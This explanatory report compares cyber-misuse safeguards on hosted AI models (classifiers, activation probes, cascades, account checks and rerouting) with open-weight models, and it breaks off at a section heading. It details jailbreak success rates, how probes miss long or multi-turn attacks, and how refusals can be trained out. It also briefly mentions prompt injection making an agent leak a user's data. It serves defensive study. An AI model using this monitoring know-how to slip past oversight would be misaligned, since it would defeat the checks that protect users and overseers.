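# Detecting malware development and data theft in hosted AI models, and the comparison with open-weight models

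## What are inference-time safeguards, and why do open weights escape them?

An inference-time safeguard is a check that runs while an AI model is in use and is separate from the model's training. Companies that offer AI models over the internet, such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), put these checks between their users and their models. Some look for cyber misuse, such as requests to write malware or to move stolen files off a victim's computer. All of these checks depend on users reaching the model through the company. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run it on their own machines, and there is no longer an obvious place to put a check.

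### Weights, inference and agents

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. Developers adjust billions of weights during training, and the resulting values hold what the model has learned. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the program runs a user's text through the weights to produce new text. Any computer with the file and enough processing power can do this. The largest models need a set of specialised chips, which people can rent.

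So it matters who has the file. A hosted model stays on the servers of its provider or a cloud company, and users reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one piece of software sends requests to another. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into seven levels of access, from those that outsiders cannot use at all to those whose weights, code and training data are free for anyone to take. Its table lists Claude 4 and GPT-5 as hosted, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as downloadable. People often call downloadable models "open source", which strictly requires more than the weights, but the weights are what matter for safeguards.

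A cloud company can also add its own checks to an open-weight model that it hosts, but a customer who dislikes them can run the same weights elsewhere. For this reason, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitoring, classifiers and user bans as measures that nobody can apply universally once weights are public. Closed weights could also leak, and a thief who copied them would have the model without its checks, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

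Much cyber work now involves an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools with little human oversight. A person sets a goal, and the model writes a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. Ordinary software runs the command and sends the result back to the model as new input, and the model then writes the next command. This loop can repeat many times without human input.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, while the commands it issues often run on the user's computer. The provider can therefore read every command and any results sent back to the model, but it can't see the rest of the computer or who owns it.

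### One request, two routes

A user might ask a model for a program that compresses all the documents in a folder and uploads them to a remote server each night. Many people want such a program for backups, but someone who has broken into another person's laptop might want it to steal files.

A hosted service typically first checks which account sent a request, and the provider can treat accounts differently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, by contrast, security professionals who prove who they are and describe their work get classifiers that block less.

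Next, a classifier, which is a separate AI system, checks the input and scores how likely the request is to be misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each built from a Claude model to detect a particular type of harm. In August 2025, if a classifier flagged possible malware, Anthropic could add instructions to the prompt to steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic set its cyber classifiers to block whole categories of request.

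The model then processes the request and may decline it, because its developer trained it to. While the model runs, some providers also scan its internal activations for signs of misuse. An output check then screens the answer, much as the input check screened the question, because an innocent-looking question can still lead to a harmful answer.

Last, the provider may store the exchange. In offline monitoring, staff and software can later search stored conversations for patterns that no single request reveals. A user who asks for a backup script on Monday and on Tuesday asks how to hide it from antivirus software is more suspicious than one who asks only for the script. Anthropic requires this storage for its verification programme, with some exceptions, and by default has people review what the automated systems flag.

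An agent's requests go through the checks again at each turn of its loop, which makes the volume huge. Anthropic put it at trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and wanted to handle them with little extra computing power and little disruption to harmless conversations. Not every provider runs every step, and Bengio and colleagues found that developers' approaches to safeguards vary widely.

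If the same user downloads an open-weight model and types the same request, the text goes directly to the model and the answer comes directly back, perhaps on a computer with no internet connection.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | The provider can verify, restrict or ban the user | Gone: there is no account |
| Input check | Classifiers score the request | Gone, unless the user installs one |
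| Model | Runs on the provider's servers, with its trained refusals | Runs locally, with refusals that the user can alter |
| Output check | Classifiers score the answer and can stop it | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Stored log | The provider may keep it and search it for patterns | Only what the user chooses to keep |

Someone running a local model can also run a classifier beside it, and a company that hosts a model for its staff might have good reasons to do so. But on a private machine, the user whom the classifier would monitor decides whether to install it.

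Releasing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to fix problems later. A hosted provider that discovers a weakness can patch its safeguards for everyone at once or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but cannot make anyone use it or recall copies already downloaded. Download sites can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual wrongdoers. It does little to stop determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere.

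The provider's lack of control is part of why people choose open weights. AISI counts among their benefits that users can host them privately, send no data back to a provider, and rely on a model that no provider will change or retire. Defenders sometimes need models without a provider's checks as well. In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the guardrails on hosted Claude models misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the work.

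### Refusal training and external safeguards

One safeguard in the table, training the model to refuse, still works at least partly when the model runs on a private machine. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, usually by showing them examples of good answers and by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Anthropic trains Claude in this way to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. The model's weights produce refusals the same way they produce any other answer, without a separate program.

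Refusals are trained into a model's weights, so a freshly downloaded model will still refuse some requests even when no company is running it. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and further training can often remove the refusals.

A classifier on a hosted service is separate from the model. It has its own weights or instructions, which users never receive, and the provider can tighten, loosen or replace it without retraining the model. The definition of inference-time safeguards given at the start covers only external safeguards like this one. It excludes refusal training, even though refusals appear during inference.

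Hosted providers combine refusals with classifiers and offline monitoring because refusals alone leave gaps. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the classifiers and offline monitoring to deal with, and a downloaded model lacks both of these layers.

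Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper in remarks to CBS News. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home and do what you like with it. He called the safeguards on an open-weight model "effectively meaningless". That seems about right for a capable attacker, but it is too strong for ordinary users because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many of them have neither the skill nor any reason to remove the refusals.

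### Malware and data exfiltration

Malware is harmful software, such as viruses, spyware and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects official definitions that differ slightly. Some require that the program enter a system covertly, and others that it infect a host. Many count software as malware if someone intends it to do something unauthorised that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

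Malware development is hard to detect from text because whether code is malware can depend on who uses it. IT departments routinely use tools to control computers remotely, and an intruder's malware may contain the same code. Anthropic also counts improving, modifying or debugging malware as malware development, so a request to fix one broken function can qualify even if the user never asks for a complete program.

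Anthropic's working definition of data exfiltration for its classifiers is moving data from the owner's devices to devices outside the owner's control, either straight to the attacker or through a familiar cloud service. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, treats exfiltration as the stage of an attack at which the intruder steals data from the network. The nightly upload program from earlier fits Anthropic's definition if the documents belong to someone else who hasn't agreed to the upload, but it is a backup if they belong to the user. The code could be identical in both cases, so a classifier has to rely on whatever else the conversation contains.

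People who work on AI also use "data exfiltration" to describe an agent leaking its own user's data. An assistant with access to a person's mailbox might send the contents to a stranger because a web page it opened contained hidden instructions (prompt injection). An agent might also move data somewhere it shouldn't without any attacker involved. In both cases the user is the victim and would want a monitor to step in. OpenAI similarly treats malicious people using a model and a model taking unauthorised actions as distinct pathways to harm. For unauthorised actions, it runs dedicated monitors that check Astra's reasoning and behaviour and can halt a task.

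This section concerns people who use a model to steal someone else's data. They write the prompts, may lie about their purpose, and have good reason to look for a model without checks. Safeguards against them have to work without the user's cooperation, while safeguards against an assistant leaking data can usually rely on it.

Purpose and ownership often don't show in the text, so a safeguard will miss some harmful requests and flag some legitimate ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it flags. If a provider makes a given classifier flag requests more readily, both rates usually rise.

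Two questions remain. The first is what the checks on hosted models detect and how much legitimate work they also block. The second is whether these checks make hosted models safer than local ones, since a thief turned away by one service may be able to get the same help from a downloaded model.

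## Which cyber requests do providers block, and which do they allow?

Before building a classifier, a provider has to decide what it should flag, which is unusually hard in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, as OpenAI pointed out in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). For example, companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and a good tester does most of what a real intruder would. People in the field call such tasks dual use.

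The problem extends well beyond security work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity the company had seen in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. A provider that blocked all such requests would also block most ordinary use of its models.

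Providers sort cyber requests into categories and decide how to treat each category, but their safeguards don't always work as intended.

### Anthropic's four categories for Claude Fable 5

In July 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed list of what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should and should not block. The list has four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The model had returned to service on 1 July after a 19-day suspension over a jailbreak, and the list was online by 3 July, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

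Anthropic's prohibited category covers nearly everything to do with malware. It includes writing, improving and repairing malware, spreading it through phishing messages or infected documents, and setting up the servers from which attackers control infected machines. It also includes hiding from antivirus software, tampering with logs, encrypting someone's files for ransom, and exfiltrating stolen data. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block all of these requests.

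High-risk dual use covers much of a penetration tester's work, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software), getting past a login, and moving from one machine to the next inside a network. These tasks aren't classed as malware or exfiltration, but an intruder often has to do some of them before stealing data. In Anthropic's view, whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. Since Anthropic could not yet limit Fable 5's abilities to people it trusted, it expected to block these requests for now.

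The low-risk category covers tasks that people use more for defence than for attack, such as scanning systems open to the public internet, gathering published information about a network, or researching the dark web. It has no items on malware or exfiltration. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, accepting some needless blocks to miss fewer harmful requests.

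Benign use includes fixing known flaws, configuring firewalls, reading logs, responding to break-ins, general IT administration and ordinary debugging. It also includes reverse engineering malware (taking a malicious program apart to learn what it does). Anthropic does not intend to block any of this, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

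Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover cryptocurrency wallet theft or scams that involve no malware, though the company has separate classifiers for some excluded topics.

### The reason for the lines

Anthropic regards all security capabilities as dual use to some degree, and prohibits those that help attackers far more than they help defenders. This rule works well for ransomware, because defenders such as a hospital's IT department have little use for a new strain.

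The argument that defenders gain little is weaker for exfiltration, because security teams sometimes copy data out of their own network to test whether anyone notices. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise both exfiltration and the evasion of security software, but prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and turn up often in real attacks. That is a reasonable but different ground for a ban.

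Under Anthropic's policy, Fable 5's classifiers should block searches for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, if other widely available models could not easily find them. If many models can already find a flaw, Anthropic counts the search as low-risk and thinks it better to let Fable 5 find and fix the flaw too. The boundary should therefore move as rival models improve, including those that anyone can download. The malware items have no such exception, so Anthropic prohibits simple spyware even if the user could get the same code from many other places.

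### Fine lines around malware

Debugging is on the benign list, but debugging malware is prohibited. If a user asks why a program crashes, the right category depends on what the program is for, which the code alone may not show.

The distinction between developing malware and reverse engineering it is easier to justify. An analyst who learns how a malicious program works can write a rule to detect it, clean up infected machines and warn other people. A clear explanation of the program would also help someone write a similar one, but presumably less than finished code would.

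Anthropic has been inconsistent about malware analysis. In early October 2026, it warned on a web page that its classifiers might interrupt such work on its generally available models, and advised professionals to apply for verified access. The warning is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's list, which labels malware analysis benign, but it fits Hugging Face's experience earlier in the year, when safeguards on Claude models blocked its reverse engineering. A later version of the page omits the warning, but Anthropic still lists malware analysis among the work for which verified defenders get access.

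### The simpler scheme for Opus and Sonnet

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used only two categories for restricted cyber requests to its Opus and Sonnet models, which are separate lines from Fable. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defines prohibited use as activity that is almost always malicious and has little or no defensive application, with mass data exfiltration and ransomware code as examples. High-risk dual use covers activity with legitimate defensive applications, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive security tools. Anthropic blocked both categories by default, but verified professionals could ask it to lift the blocks on dual-use work.

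Fable 5's list prohibits exfiltrating stolen data in any quantity, while the Opus and Sonnet page mentions only "mass" exfiltration. Both lists give examples and are not complete, so they don't show that Anthropic let Opus users steal data in small amounts.

Anthropic replaced this page on 6 October 2026, and the new version was still in place on 2 December. It describes three levels of access for verified users of newer Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, and lists activities that Anthropic prohibits at every level: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The list doesn't mention malware or exfiltration. Anthropic presents it as partial, and its general usage policy still applies, so the omission doesn't show that either is now allowed. However, the new list gives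 professionals less guidance than the July list did.

### OpenAI's rules

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by leading AI developers, reports that every member firm's safety framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that firms can find it hard to set thresholds and develop mitigations. The firms' rules for users vary much more than their views of the risk.

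OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, address cyber misuse in a single line, which bans "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. OpenAI announced this version on 21 October. The changelog lists new rules on matters such as training rival models and protecting children, but none on cyber misuse.

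The detail is in the system cards, the safety documents that OpenAI publishes with its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from February 2026, has three main groups of cyber requests:

- Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that someone could plausibly misuse. OpenAI trained the model to help with it fully.
- High-risk dual use covers work such as complex exploitation or scanning on a large scale, as long as it involves no active exfiltration or malware deployment. The model was to give as much help as it could while leaving out the risky information.
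- Harmful actions include executable malware, credential theft and data exfiltration, where these are unauthorised or destructive and take place on other people's systems. The model was to refuse them or steer towards a safer answer.

As an alternative to refusal, OpenAI sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills, according to *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers from the same period. A user whose request looked risky might therefore still get an answer, but from a less capable model.

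OpenAI had become stricter about exploits by 3 September, when it published an updated cyber policy in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For users outside the company's trusted access programme, Astra's monitors restrict large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together. A stricter setting for higher-risk accounts blocks most of the dual-use work that Astra normally allows. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the generally available version still reviews code for security flaws and patches them, but refuses to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates that a flaw is real.

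### Google's rules

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates "spam, phishing, or malware", or that helps people harm or disrupt someone else's infrastructure or services. It does not mention exfiltration, but stealing data would normally break its rules on illegal activity and privacy. Google last modified the policy on 17 December 2024, and that version was still in place in August 2026. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the 2024 revision introduced no new rules but made the bans on phishing and malware explicit.

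The policy has no separate category for dual-use work, but Google may make exceptions for purposes such as education or science, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A security researcher could argue that either applies, but can't tell from the policy whether Google would agree. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also has a framework for severe risks, which *Frontier safety* lists at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The laboratory publishes its mitigation plans in safety reports on individual models.

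### Where the three companies differ

All three companies forbid people to use their models for malware attacks. They differ most in how they handle dangerous requests from legitimate professionals.

OpenAI makes authorisation part of its definition of harm, and also bars dual-use work done without permission or beyond its limits. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 prohibits certain kinds of task whether or not the user has permission. Anthropic's approach is easier to apply, because a classifier can recognise a type of task more reliably than it can tell whether a contract exists. OpenAI's rule is fairer to defenders in principle, but the company needs a way to find out who has permission.

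The companies also treat malware analysis differently. Anthropic classed it as benign in its July list for Fable 5, whereas in February OpenAI included malware reverse engineering among the uses that its trusted access programme supports. Anthropic's pages from October are closer to OpenAI's position than to the July list.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they treat scale. OpenAI built its categories around sustained campaigns by capable attackers. It treats basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as a separate, more conventional kind of abuse, which its usage policies also forbid. Anthropic's list doesn't distinguish by scale, so a crude app for spying on a partner's phone is in the same category as a tool for attacking a bank.

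The gap is probably smaller in practice than these differences suggest. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests to create malware. By September it was also withholding most exploit work from ordinary users, as Anthropic was with Fable 5.

### Six requests, sorted

The placements below follow from the wording of Anthropic's July list and are not the company's own rulings.

| Request | Category | What the text may not show |
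|---|---|---|
| Explain what a suspicious program found on an office laptop does | Benign | Nothing that changes the category |
| Repair a password-stealing program that has stopped working | Prohibited | Nothing that changes the category |
| Copy a folder of documents to a remote server every night | Benign, or prohibited if the documents are stolen | Who owns the documents |
| Write a working exploit for a flaw in a company's web server | High-risk dual use | Whether the company agreed to a test |
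| List the computers that a company has exposed to the internet | Low-risk dual use | Whether the company asked for the survey |
| Send fake customer records out of a company's network to test its alarms | Probably prohibited | Whether the company ordered the test |

The answers to four of these requests depend on permission or ownership, while the requests about the suspicious program and the password stealer get the same answer no matter who asks.

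The test with fake records is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's item concerns stolen data, and records that a company made up and sent out itself are not stolen. But Anthropic prohibits exfiltration even though it knows defenders practise it, so its classifiers would probably block the request. Under OpenAI's February definition, the test would not count as a harmful action if the company had approved it and owned the systems at both ends.

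Whether a model completes an exploit request can depend heavily on what the provider knows about the user. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a looser configuration for approved defenders.

A thief could easily write "I have permission" in the prompt. OpenAI bars harmful activity even when the user presents it as testing or research. Anthropic bans requests with stated malicious intent, but this ban applies only to people who admit what they are doing.

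## How does a safeguard decide while the model is answering?

Once a provider has decided which requests to block, it needs software to apply those rules to every conversation while the model is answering. It could use a second, equally capable model to check each exchange, but that might double the cost of the service. Providers have therefore looked for cheap checks to run on every conversation, so that they can reserve expensive ones for those that already look suspicious.

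### From a written policy to a classifier

A text classifier is a language model used only to score text for misuse, usually between 0 and 1. The provider chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags anything that scores above it.

To learn this job, the classifier needs many examples labelled with the right answers, but real examples of serious misuse are rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers generated the examples instead. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to block and to allow, and had a language model write requests and answers to match. They could label each example because they knew which part of the list it illustrated. They also made altered copies so that the classifier would not depend on one style of wording.

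For instance, an item that bans password-stealing malware could yield hundreds of requests for such programs. Another item that allows security teaching could yield questions about how password stealers work and how to remove them. The classifier needs both sets because, if trained only on the harmful requests, it might learn to flag any mention of stolen passwords. If the policy changes, the provider can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

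The 2025 system used one classifier to score the user's request and a second to score the answer as the model wrote it, so the second could stop an answer partway. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about four conversations in a thousand. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which is a large increase for a service that handles trillions of tokens.

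*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found that some harmful answers look innocent unless the classifier can compare them with the question. Its "exchange classifier" therefore reads the question, then checks the answer against it one batch of tokens at a time. It stores its earlier computation so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each batch. This design performed better in testing but needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

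Both teams built their classifiers to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their figures may not apply to cyber misuse. Cyber misuse is probably harder to detect. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that harmful cyber requests can resemble both everyday programming and defensive work. Far more people ask for help with code that moves files as part of their job than ask for help with nerve agents.

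### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer and uses them to choose the next token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The model already computes them to write its answer, so the probe adds only a small amount of arithmetic.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which scores each token with one formula:

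score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at that token, and w is the probe's own list of numbers, of the same length. To calculate w·h, the computer multiplies each activation by the matching number in w and adds up the results. During training, the numbers in w become large and positive for activations that tend to be high in harmful conversations, and negative for those that tend to be high in harmless ones. The number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the total z into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05.

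Cunningham and colleagues used two of Google's open-weight Gemma models to estimate how much computation a probe saves compared with a separate classifier. A probe that reads every layer of the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the smaller model as a classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The team trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. The probe takes little compute, yet it did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often, though, so it is better suited to picking out conversations for a closer look than to making the final decision.

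A probe is specific to the model whose activations it was trained on, and only someone who runs that model can read those activations. A business that uses Claude through the API can run its own text classifier on the traffic, but it can't attach a probe.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe scores every token, but the provider has to make one decision about whether to stop the answer or let it continue. Averaging the scores works for short prompts but fails for long ones, because twenty suspicious tokens among 900,000 harmless ones barely change the average.

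Using the highest single score avoids this problem, but in a very long prompt, some harmless token will probably get a high score by chance, and the safeguard will flag the whole conversation. The workable methods average the scores over short stretches of text and flag the conversation if the average for any stretch is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 tokens when they trained their probe. In use, they switched to a running average, which the computer updates at each token:

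new average = a × latest score + (1 − a) × previous average

The constant a is between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly old tokens lose influence on the average. This version is convenient because the computer has to store only one number between tokens. The averaging applies to the raw totals, before the sigmoid.

Training a probe to score unfinished answers is also difficult because each training label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them may go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The team therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe can give the opening a low score without penalty and raise the score later. A confident false alarm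 in a harmless conversation gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag in live use cuts off the rest of the answer.

### Google's tests on cyber requests

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyber misuse from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models, using mostly short prompts. They then tested the probes on material that differed from the training data, including coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and conversations that became malicious over several turns. For comparison, they prompted full Gemini models to judge the same texts. All the tests used what users sent, not the model's answers.

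| Method | Harmless long prompts wrongly flagged | Long attack prompts missed | Short attack prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
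| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. For further experiments, the researchers chose the version that combined this weighting with 10-token averages.

On long prompts, the results depended heavily on how the scores were combined. A plain average missed 99% of the attacks. Using the highest-scoring tokens caught them all but flagged 44% of harmless prompts, which would make the service useless for programmers with large codebases. The chosen probe kept both error rates to about 3% or less, even though its training data included no long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

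The chosen probe missed about a quarter of attacks that build up over several turns, roughly twice as many as Flash. But it wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. Either rate would be too high for a security team that asks such questions all day.

The researchers also combined all the error rates into one figure, which was 2.64% for the chosen probe and 2.04% for Flash. This figure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare and a safeguard should almost never interrupt ordinary users. It therefore doesn't mean that the probe catches 97% of attacks. In the paper's table, both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro score slightly better than every probe, although the researchers write that one probe outperforms all the language models in the comparison. Given the wide error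 bars, it is fairer to say that this probe is about as good as the language models, which is still impressive at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost.

The researchers then combined the two methods. The probe decided alone when its score was very low or very high, and passed uncertain prompts to Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower combined error than either the probe or Flash alone. One such combination beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost, although here too the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap.

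### The two-stage cascade

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe only selects which conversations a text classifier should also check. Because a flag from the probe doesn't block the answer by itself, the provider can set the probe's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues built four systems one after another, and measured their computing cost and the share of live requests that each refused:

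| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the system with two text classifiers, the smaller one read everything and passed about 10% to the larger one. It therefore accounted for about 77% of the compute, even though it was only a third of the larger one's size. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute.

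The team compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which overstates the improvement. Their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two systems before it.

The final system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges ended with a refusal. For each escalated exchange, the system combined the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier. Combining them helps because a probe and a text classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do.

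Anthropic has since applied the design to cyber misuse. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a separate language model that helps decide which escalated conversations to block. Anthropic described the same arrangement for Claude Opus 5 in July. To train the cyber classifiers, the company collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks that automated testers generated over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

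The September card describes the escalated traffic as "cyber related", which is a broader category than harmful traffic. If the probe selects by topic, it would send most of a security professional's work to the second stage, where the text classifier would have to distinguish attackers from defenders almost on its own.

The classifiers block different things on different Claude models, even when the weights are identical. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, differ only in their safeguards. With Opus 5, Anthropic stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which developers do to fix their own programs, and it did the same for Fable 5.1. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to work because they lack the source. This boundary is sensible because the conversation shows whether a program is source code or compiled, but often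 doesn't show what the user intends. Anthropic also puts lighter safeguards on less capable models. Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### The cost of a cascade, worked through

Suppose a probe escalates 5% of traffic to a text classifier, which costs 30% as much to run on an exchange as the model's own response. The figures are made up, although 5% is close to what Anthropic measured. Running the classifier on everything would add 30% to the provider's costs. Running it only on escalated traffic would add 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5%, plus the negligible cost of the probe. If a million responses cost $10,000 to produce, the provider would pay $150 for checks instead of $3,000.

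The saving comes with some loss of detection. Suppose the probe escalates 98% of harmful requests, and the classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the probe escalates 980 and the classifier flags 931 of those, or about 93% of the total, so 69 get through. If the classifier checked all traffic itself at the same 95% rate, it would miss 50.

The text classifier can't catch a harmful request that the probe doesn't escalate. The provider can lower the probe's threshold so that it escalates more requests, but the returns diminish. If the probe escalated 10% of traffic and caught 99% of harmful requests, the added cost would double to 3% and the overall detection rate would rise only to about 94%. The savings also depend on what users are doing. For a customer who does only security work, the probe might escalate most requests, and the added cost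 would rise back towards 30%.

This calculation simplifies how real systems work. Anthropic's cascade blends the two scores, and a safeguard that checks an answer as the model writes it has several chances to catch a harmful answer or interrupt a harmless one. The calculation also leaves out how many flagged requests are actually harmful, which depends on how rare misuse is.

### What happens after a flag

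A provider has several options once a safeguard flags a request, and can combine them:

- It can block the answer, either before it begins or partway through.
- It can hand the request to a model with weaker cyber skills.
- It can log the exchange for offline monitoring.
- It can send the case to human reviewers, who may act against the account.

In December 2025, OpenAI listed blocking, rerouting and escalation for enforcement among its responses. For enforcement, it combines automated and human review and takes into account how serious the activity is, whether the user has done it before, and what the law requires.

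Anthropic relies heavily on rerouting for its Fable models. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 does the same on most interfaces. At the June launch, developers who used the API got a blocked response unless they had built their own fallback, according to the newsletter Natural 20's *Mythos 5 Just Got Released*. Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable sessions triggered a fallback on average, a figure that also includes fallbacks triggered by requests about biology and chemistry and by attempts to copy the model.

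Rerouting makes sense if the weaker model is much less dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 attempts, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245. A user whose request is rerouted to Opus 4.8 therefore loses most of that ability but may still get useful help, subject to Opus 4.8's own safeguards. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concludes that the model gives users no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, though this holds only as long as the classifiers catch the request.

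Providers also have to decide whether to tell users when a safeguard changes how their request is handled. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic planned to alter its handling of some requests about developing frontier AI models without informing users, but reversed the plan within 48 hours after a strong backlash. Users now always see when they have been switched to Opus 4.8. Malicious users can also learn from this notice that a check has fired, but switching silently is worse for everyone else, because a programmer who unknowingly received a weaker model's work might trust code that they would otherwise have checked.

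### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclose

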